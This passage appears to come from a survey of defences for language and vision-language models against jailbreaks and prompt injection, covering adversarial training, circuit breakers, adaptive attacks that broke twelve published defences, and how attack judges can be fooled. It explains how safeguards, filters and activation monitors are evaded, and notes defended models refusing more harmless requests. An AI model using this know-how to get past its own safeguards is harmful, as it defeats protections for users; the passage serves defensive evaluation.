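The last row of the table shows the effect of adding adversarial training during LLaVA's second stage, when the model learns to follow instructions. The researchers used three PGD steps per update and a budget of 4/255, and computed the perturbations using gradients through the whole model. Under the strong attack, the caption score rose by 1.9 points and accuracy on questions by 4.3 points. On unaltered images, they fell by 4.0 and 2.4 points. This training may not be worthwhile for a service that rarely faces attacks.

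Malik and colleagues call this end-to-end training, but their best version updated only the projection layer and the language model. When they also updated the encoder, the caption score under attack dropped from 43.5 to 35.1. They infer that the encoder's pretrained robustness needs to be protected from this later training.

The same procedure failed with the ordinary CLIP encoder. The caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the strong attack still reduced performance to zero. Small changes to the pixels distort this encoder's features so badly that the language model apparently can't learn to correct them.

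Using an ordinary encoder alongside a robust one didn't help either. In a separate test with a different robust encoder, the average score at 4/255 was 53.6 with the robust encoder alone, 10.0 with CLIP alone and 12.7 with both. The attacker can target the weaker encoder, so the combination is hardly safer than CLIP alone.

### Fewer toxic answers without jailbreak training

None of this training included jailbreaks, but Malik and colleagues tested the models with white-box jailbreak images and about 1,200 prompts designed to elicit toxic text. The table gives the number of outputs that the classifier Detoxify labeled toxic.

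| Encoder in LLaVA | ε = 16/255 | ε = 64/255 | ε = 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Adversarial pretraining | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| The same, with adversarial training inside LLaVA | 196 | 252 | 261 |

At the smallest budget, toxic outputs fell by about two thirds, from 573 to 196. Most of the improvement came from the pretrained encoder, which fits the earlier finding that perturbations act mainly through the visual features. The extra adversarial training removed only another 10 to 21 toxic outputs.

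The study doesn't report how many toxic outputs the model produced with unaltered images, so it isn't clear how many of the remaining toxic outputs the attack caused. Some of these prompts lead a model to produce toxic text even without an attack.

The search for jailbreak images was also imperfect. With the original CLIP, it produced more toxic outputs at 16/255 than at 64/255, so a better search might produce higher counts for the robust models too.

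### What a fixed budget is worth

Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness within or beyond its budget, since PGD may miss the worst perturbation in both training and testing. Still, the robustness it produces can extend beyond that budget. The second toy classifier seemed preferable at 8/255 because it relied on fewer pixels. For the same reason, an attacker needs a budget of 64/255 to change its answer, compared with 7/255 for the first classifier. Real encoders sometimes behave similarly. Schlarmann and colleagues ran Qi and colleagues' jailbreak attack on LLaVA with 40 harmful instructions. Without an attack, the model complied with 12 instructions using the original CLIP and 13 using FARE. At 32/255, eight times FARE's training budget, the counts were 28 and 16. At 64/255 they were 36 and 23, so FARE still helped, but the attack clearly increased compliance even with FARE. The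 researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness.

In the later study, LLaVA produced more toxic outputs with FARE than with the original CLIP at a perturbation budget of 128/255. The adversarially pretrained encoder was much more robust at that budget, which is 32 times the one used for the training inside LLaVA. Models trained at the same budget can therefore behave very differently at larger ones, and developers can only find out how theirs behaves by testing it at those larger budgets.

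How much this matters depends on the attacker. A third party who wants the model to output a particular false sentence has to change the image more if the encoder is robust, and an attentive user might notice. This advantage is small for FARE, since Malik and colleagues found that attacks with a chosen caption largely succeeded again at 8/255, while their own models still resisted them. A malicious user can change the image by any amount, so the results for large changes matter most against them. If they have downloaded the model, they can also replace FARE with the original CLIP, because FARE was designed to be interchangeable with it.

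### Training against text suffixes

For text, the developer replaces the pixel budget with a rule about which tokens the attacker may add, for example any suffix s up to a certain length. Adversarial training then becomes

min over θ of the average of [ max over s of −log p(refusal | request + s) ]

The inner search is even more expensive than with images, because GCG needs many more runs of the model than PGD.

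R2D2 is a version of the open seven-billion-parameter Mistral model trained against GCG. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) compared it with Mistral's ordinary chat model in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. GCG succeeded in 88.7% of attempts on the ordinary model and 7.8% on R2D2. R2D2 resisted other attacks less well. When a second language model rewrote the requests, 59.9% of attempts succeeded on R2D2, compared with 69.5% on the ordinary model. Supplying the opening of a harmful answer succeeded in 46.9% of attempts on R2D2. R2D2 also scored lower than the ordinary model on a test of general conversation (6.0 compared with 7.6), although the two models' training also differed in other ways.

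GCG's low success rate against R2D2 overstated the model's safety. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* later reported a 100% success rate against it. R2D2 had learned to resist one way of searching for suffixes, but other inputs could still overcome its refusals.

### Disrupting harmful internal states

Zou and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with circuit breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal states when it writes a harmful answer. Very different attacks may lead to similar internal states, so a developer who disrupts those states doesn't have to anticipate every input.

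It uses two sets of examples, one of harmful answers and one of ordinary conversations. Let a₀ be the activations of the original model on a text and a those of the model in training. The two losses are

- on harmful answers: max(0, cos(a₀, a))
- on ordinary conversations: ‖a₀ − a‖

The first loss pushes the new activations away from the direction of the old ones until the two are at right angles. If the old activation a₀ is (4, 0), a new activation of (4, 0) has a loss of 1, (3, 3) a loss of 0.71 and (0, 3) a loss of 0. Once the activations are at right angles, the model should be unable to continue the harmful answer. The second loss preserves the model's ordinary behaviour.

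A model that already refuses harmful requests well rarely enters the states that this training needs to disrupt. Zou and colleagues therefore removed the requests from some examples and kept only the answers, so the model had nothing to refuse. They also added refusals to the ordinary set so that the model would still refuse when it had before.

| Model | Average success over ten tests | GCG | Supplied opening | Conversation score |
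|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 76.7% | 88.7% | 95.0% | 7.60 |
| Mistral, R2D2 | 31.7% | 7.8% | 46.9% | 6.00 |
| Mistral, circuit breakers | 9.8% | 11.2% | 4.9% | 7.53 |
| Llama 3, ordinary | 38.1% | 44.5% | 84.9% | 8.05 |
| Llama 3, circuit breakers | 3.8% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 8.00 |

One of the ten tests used the harmful requests without any attack. R2D2, which was trained against GCG, resisted that attack slightly better than circuit breakers did, but circuit breakers worked against a much wider range of attacks. The models' conversation scores hardly changed, but they refused more requests from real conversations. Llama 3's refusal rate on these requests rose from 2.2% to 6.2%, and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%.

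The method also worked on images without a robust encoder. Zou and colleagues added circuit breakers to a newer LLaVA model and attacked it with PGD at ε = 32/255, using 133 harmful requests. The model complied 84% less often than the original, while its scores on two tests of ordinary image tasks stayed within 0.5%. Instructing the original model to avoid harmful answers didn't help against the attack. Circuit breakers act on the answer's content and don't depend on recognising the image correctly, so the pixel budget matters less to this defence, but it does nothing against a false description. A developer who wants protection from both kinds of attack would need a robust encoder too.

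Circuit breakers depend on their training examples differently than R2D2 does. When Zou and colleagues trained separate models on six categories of harm, each model resisted attacks best in the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category such as illegal activities carried over to other categories better than training on a narrower one, cybercrime.

They also tried reading the model's activations without changing them. A small classifier checked the activations at every token of the answer and stopped the model when it detected harm. Over five tests, the best version reduced the average attack success rate on Mistral from 80.6% to 14.3%, compared with 11.2% for circuit breakers. The attacker didn't know about the classifier and didn't try to deceive it.

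The method's own developers produced all these results, and they chose its settings using attacks from the same benchmark and tested only single exchanges. R2D2's results had looked just as reassuring, with GCG succeeding in 7.8% of attempts, until a different attack succeeded in 100%.

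## How defences are tested against attackers who adapt

Circuit breakers had passed a much broader test than R2D2, but they did no better against an attacker who adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked the text version with a method that used the defended model's responses to improve the attack. Its success rate was 100% on a standard set of harmful requests.

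### A fixed list and a free choice

Many studies test a defence D on a list of n known attacks. They measure the average

(1/n) · Σᵢ S(aᵢ, D)

where S(a, D) is the probability that attack a succeeds against D. An attacker who has studied the defence looks instead for

max over a of S(a, D), for every input a that the attacker may submit.

A defence can block every attack on a test list and still fail against one that isn't on it. Suppose 100 listed attacks all fail. If future attacks came at random from the same source as the list, this would be good evidence that the defence rarely fails, because a defence with a true failure rate of 3% would block all 100 only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). But attackers don't choose at random, because they drop what fails and build on what nearly works. Developers also often train or tune a defence on known attacks, so the list may measure little more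 than how well the defence blocks those particular attacks.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Nasr and colleagues take their standard from computer security, where a system has to remain secure even if the attacker knows its design. They also assume the attacker has plenty of computing power, and they don't consider a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. When a defence survives testing, its credibility depends on how hard the testers tried to break it.

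Generic optimisation attacks don't meet this standard either. Running GCG unchanged against a new defence, for example, shows only whether the defence stops GCG. Nasr and colleagues think defences for language models are tested less well now than defences for image classifiers were a decade ago.

### Twelve defences retested

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, retested 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers. They used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers, choosing whichever seemed most promising for each defence. They presented the results at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

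The defences fall into four classes. Prompting defences add instructions or markers to keep the model on its real task. Training defences fine-tune the model on examples of attacks, as circuit breakers do. Filters put a separate classifier before or after the model. The last class relies on a secret, such as a hidden test task that reveals whether some text has taken control of the model. Ten of the 12 defences, including all the prompting and training defences, failed about 90% of the time or more.

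Eight of the defences protect an assistant that uses tools, such as a calendar, from instructions planted by a third party. The table shows results for seven of these with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant. It leaves out the eighth, MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model trained to resist planted instructions. The fixed attack is a standard template, and the adaptive attack is an automated search with up to 800 tries per scenario. The median covers only the scenarios where the search succeeded.

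| Defence | Class | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
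| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard look perfect against the fixed attack. PIGuard made the attacker's work harder, but it also cut the number of ordinary tasks the assistant completed by about half. Even a model with no defence can look safe against the fixed attack, which never succeeded against an unprotected GPT-5 Mini. The search succeeded against the same model in 75% of scenarios.

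With Llama 3.3 as the assistant, the search got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker had no information about the defence and 95% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it.

Human attackers did better still. More than 500 people entered a contest with $20,000 in prizes, and together they beat every challenge. On the 29 scenarios attempted by both people and the automated search, people succeeded in all 29 and the search in 69%. This comparison favours the humans, since many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. The best participant who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

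The study doesn't show that every defence fails. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the assistant commits to a plan before it reads any untrusted text, because their attack could not have worked in most of the scenarios. Such systems can handle only some tasks. GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack, and attacks on it succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time, depending on the defence. The researchers expect a larger budget would raise these figures, but they didn't test this. They used different benchmarks for different defences, so the percentages can't be used to rank all 12 defences.

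They also chose to study each defence in isolation. The closest they came to testing a layered system was putting PIGuard in front of MetaSecAlign. The search still succeeded in 64% of scenarios, but the median number of tries rose to 93.

### What this means for images

None of the 12 tests used images, so the 100% success rate against circuit breakers is not direct evidence about the version for LLaVA, which had reduced compliance under PGD by 84%.

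Nasr and colleagues write that simple programs such as PGD break the defences of image classifiers more reliably than any person could. Their own text attacks are less reliable, and gradient methods for text work so inconsistently that the team used one against only a single defence. A developer who protects a VLM against altered images can therefore run a fairly strong automated test, provided that the attack accounts for the defence. Testers who only type text would miss attacks that use images.

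Xu and colleagues tested PDA, their method of splitting up questions about an image, with adaptive attacks that optimised images against the variety of questions PDA generates. Accuracy on general questions fell from 75% under ordinary PGD to 70% under the most effective adaptive attack, compared with between 40% and 45% without a defence.

That is encouraging, but the search was probably weak. An attack that combined two adaptive strategies left accuracy at 74%, while one of the strategies alone lowered it to 70%. Ordinary PGD also left the undefended model with 39% accuracy at ε = 8/255, although Malik and colleagues had reduced the same model's accuracy to zero with the same budget.

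### A defence broken and rebuilt

JBShield, a defence for text models, looks for signs of harmful content and of jailbreaking in a model's activations. Its developers adapted the GCG attack to it and reported a 0% success rate, but they described the attack only briefly and published no code for it. In May 2026, Derya and Sunar (*Revisiting JBShield*) tried an adapted attack again on Llama 3 with eight billion parameters. It succeeded 46.2% of the time on average over five set-ups, and 53.4% in the most successful one. When JBShield also corrected the model's activations, the highest success rate was 30.7%.

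These rates count only the requests for which the search produced a suffix. In the best set-up, the search produced one for 88 of 100 requests, so the attack succeeded on 47 of the 100.

An adaptive test can also give misleading results if the attack is poor. The first version of Derya and Sunar's attack succeeded with at most 6% of its suffixes. If they had stopped there, they would have largely confirmed the original claim.

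They then built a replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), which compares a request's refusal signal with those of ordinary harmless and harmful requests. Suppose the signal is a single number that averages 0.3 for harmless requests and −0.3 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. A request with a signal of 0 is three standard deviations from either average, so RTV flags it as unusual. The real method uses 15 numbers, from three layers and five token positions, and accounts for correlations between them.

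RTV caught all 164 suffixes from the attack on JBShield when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary requests, and 81% of them when it was set to flag 1%. Derya and Sunar then designed new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The best succeeded on 7% of requests and needed 13 times as many search steps.

Most of these searches hit the 600-step limit, so a larger budget might raise the 7%. But the successful ones took only 181 steps on average, so the increase would probably be small. RTV has clearer weaknesses against other attacks. It caught 58% of one kind of natural-sounding jailbreak, while JBShield caught 77%, and it caught 88% of ordinary GCG suffixes, while JBShield caught 98%. Derya and Sunar tested only one text model, and nobody else has yet had a comparable chance to break their defence.

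AI agents may soon reduce the time testers need for such attempts. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attack algorithms that outperformed more than 30 earlier methods, and it proposes this kind of automated search as the minimum standard for testing a defence.

### Who decides that an attack succeeded

The simplest scoring rule searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts every answer without one as a successful attack, even if it is nonsense. It also wrongly counts an answer as a refusal when it opens with an apology and then gives the requested help. More elaborate judges can also count nonsense as a success, and Rando and colleagues note that many treat any answer other than a refusal as harmful.

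Human inspection is slower than automatic judging and usually better, but people also need a rule for what counts as harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a study of automatic judges, had labellers rate whether a model had tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. Measuring real danger would require experts, because most people can't tell whether technical instructions would work. Surface features can also mislead people. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), two annotators checked 80 harmful answers and disagreed on five. In two of those five, a refusal at the start had misled one of them.

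Toxicity classifiers such as Perspective and Detoxify measure hostile language. They suit tests for insults or threats, but could give a low score to dangerous advice written in a polite tone. Other classifiers detect compliance with harmful requests, and many researchers now use a general language model as the judge.

Gao compared one such classifier and three small language models with human labels on the same 596 answers. People labelled about 45% of the answers harmful. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, shows the attack success rate each judge's labels would have given.

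| Judge | Share of harmful answers it recognised | Share of its flags that were correct | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 81% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 94% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 89% | 3% |

A researcher could thus report 53% or 3% for exactly the same answers. If both error rates are known, the true rate is

reported rate × share of flags that were correct / share of harmful answers recognised

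For the classifier, this gives 53% × 0.835 / 0.974, or about 45%. The error rates must be measured on a labelled sample of the same attack's answers, since they change with the model and the attack. Gao used small judges with a single untuned instruction, so larger judges may do much better.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows how much the error rates can change. It compares four judges with human ratings of 6,642 answers from attacks on language models. When harmful and harmless answers were equally common, the judges were right only slightly more often than a coin toss. The HarmBench classifier, which agreed with people on 90% of Gao's answers, was right 45% of the time in one setting. But the labellers saw only answers that another automatic judge had flagged, which left out easy cases such as plain refusals. They rated only 1,437 of the answers harmful. The near-chance accuracy therefore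 applies to disputed answers, not to everything a model writes.

### When the judge is part of the problem

A defence can score well simply because it is similar to the method used to evaluate it. If a filter blocks every answer that a certain classifier labels harmful, and researchers then use the same classifier to count successful attacks, the measured success rate is zero by construction. Rando and colleagues point out that such a defence may still let through every harmful answer that the classifier misses.

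Attacks can also distort the score. Gao added harmless framing around harmful answers without changing the harmful part, and this reversed 57% to 100% of the language models' correct verdicts. The classifier's verdict changed in only 3.4% of cases. But when Gao used GCG with access to the classifier's weights, the classifier's verdict changed on 21 of 30 harmful answers.

Judges that look at images have a similar weakness. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (June 2026) altered unsafe images with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and asked VLMs to rate how safe the images were. One average score from Qwen2.5-VL rose from 27.9 to 83.3 out of 100. Some scoring methods were harder to mislead, and one score from LLaVA-1.5 rose by only one point.

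These judges rated pictures rather than a VLM's written answers. A text-only judge isn't exposed to this attack, which is a reason to score answers without the image where possible. The effect also hardly carried over to GPT-5, a judge with hidden weights. In a test of image quality, pictures altered using Qwen2.5-VL raised GPT-5's scores by less than one point.

### A 2% chance, repeated

Suppose an attack has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

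1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

An attack that succeeds on 2% of attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, so one study could correctly report a success rate of 2% and another 87% for the same attack on the same model. A defence that halves the rate per attempt to 1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts only to 63%.

In the human contest, 0.4% of submissions got past MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. At that rate, 500 independent submissions would have about an 87% chance of at least one success.

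How much an attacker gains from repeated attempts depends on whether the attempts are independent. A success rate of 2% could mean that the attack always works on two requests in 100 and never on the other 98. Repeating it 100 times on each request would then leave the rate at 2%. Real attacks usually fall between this case and full independence, so researchers need to measure how the success rate grows with the number of attempts.

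Repeated attempts also raise the chance that a judge's mistake is counted as a successful attack. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, an attack that draws 100 harmless answers to a request has a 63% chance of at least one false success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found this effect in an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, correcting for false alarms moved this attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

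### What a robustness report should state

To assess a claim that a defence works, a reader needs to know:

- What the attacker could see and change, including whether they knew the defence and could query it. For a commercial model, the version and test date matter too, because providers update models without notice.
- The perturbation budget or number of adversarial tokens, and how long the search ran. If success was still rising when the search stopped, the final figure is too low.
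- How many attempts each request received, and whether one success was enough. The rate should cover all requests, including those for which the search found nothing to submit.
- Who or what scored the answers, with error rates from a human-labelled sample of the same test. The judge should not also be part of the defence.
- How the system performs without an attack, both on ordinary tasks and in refusals of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.
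- Which adaptive attacks the developers tried and how these performed on the undefended model. Nasr and colleagues also ask developers to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, and to release it in a form that makes it easy for others to try.
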